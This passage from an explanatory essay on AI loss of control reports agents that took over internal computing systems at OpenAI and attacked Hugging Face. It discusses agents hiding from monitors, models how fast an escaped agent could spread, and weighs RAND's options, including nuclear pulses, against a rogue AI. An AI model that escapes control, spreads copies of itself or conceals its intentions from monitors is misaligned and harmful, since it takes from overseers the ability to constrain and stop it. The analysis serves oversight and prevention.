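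If fewer incidents come to light in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether agents have become safer or, as Carlsmith warned, better at avoiding notice. Developers could investigate by staging secret attacks and counting how many their monitors catch. A fall in real incidents would be much more reassuring if the monitors still caught nearly all the staged attacks, although a very capable agent might hide its attacks better than the exercise's designers hid theirs.

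### How long people would have

The UN's scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several weeks but could still stop them once it decided to. Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, takes a darker view, saying that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. The distinction between constraining and stopping matters because people can survive many failures to constrain an agent if somebody switches it off each time.

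How much delay people can afford depends on how quickly the agent's position improves. Suppose that an agent controls *N*₀ machines, that the number doubles every *d* days, and that people can clear at most *S* machines before the agent recovers the ones it has lost. They then have about

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{S}{N_0}$$

days to notice the agent and act. If it starts with 10 machines, doubles its number every day, and becomes impossible to remove at 10,000, people have about ten days. Hugging Face's two days would be soon enough and OpenAI's 23 would not. If the number doubles only once a week, people have about 70 days, and both responses would be in time.

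These figures are only an illustration, because the agents in July were not trying to spread copies of themselves. Computing power is also scarce enough that an escaped agent might struggle to double its machines every day. The formula still shows why a rapid increase in AI capabilities worries Carlsmith. If *d* falls by half, so does the time available, but committees and courts take just as long to act.

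A patient agent would keep doing its job until it was ready to act against humanity, so visible trouble would start only then. Responding quickly to that trouble would matter less than detecting the agent's intentions beforehand.

### If the agent has already spread

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's work on human extinction, has also studied what governments could do if they noticed a rogue AI too late. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he imagines an AI that has spread around the world, could soon cause a catastrophe, and can survive without human maintenance. He looks for measures that could work globally and that the United States could take alone at short notice.

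The most destructive of them is to explode nuclear weapons in space, sending out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would disable, since ordinary buildings provide some shielding. The attack could also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to defend themselves, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate.

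Governments could instead try to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work, and even a partial one would disrupt essential services. Vermeer's remaining option is a specialised AI built to find and defeat the rogue one. It would do less damage to everything else, but nobody has shown that it would work against a sophisticated AI, and people might lose control of it too.

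Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread this far. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, and considers prevention most important. His conclusion strongly supports the view that people could notice an agent and still be unable to stop it.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres or separating parts of a network, because they don't have global reach. These measures are the most likely to work against an agent that still runs at a few known sites and needs human workers. He also assumes that the AI can manage without people, which removes what may be humanity's greatest advantage. His analysis is therefore not evidence that people would lose from the beginning.

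Governments would need to know what was attacking them before they chose any of these measures. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. They did not learn until about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were willing to share information, took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify the agents. Rival governments might spend that time blaming each other.

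People would also have to decide whether the danger justified the cost of acting. Let *L* be the loss if the agent wins, *C* the cost of trying to stop it, and *e* the chance that the attempt works. If *p* is the chance that the agent will win unless people act, then acting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{e\,L}$$

Suppose a measure has a 20% chance of working. If it does 1% as much harm as defeat would, people should use it once they think the chance of defeat is above 5%. If it does 30% as much harm, it is never worth using, because the chance of defeat would have to be above 150%. Vermeer's nuclear option could easily be a measure of the second kind.

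On 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI would have lost a few days of results by stopping the test. Under the formula, even a tiny chance of a catastrophe would have justified stopping it. The people on duty did not need to believe that the agents could defeat humanity to switch them off. A rule requiring them to stop any test in which agents had taken over an internal system would have ended this one two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
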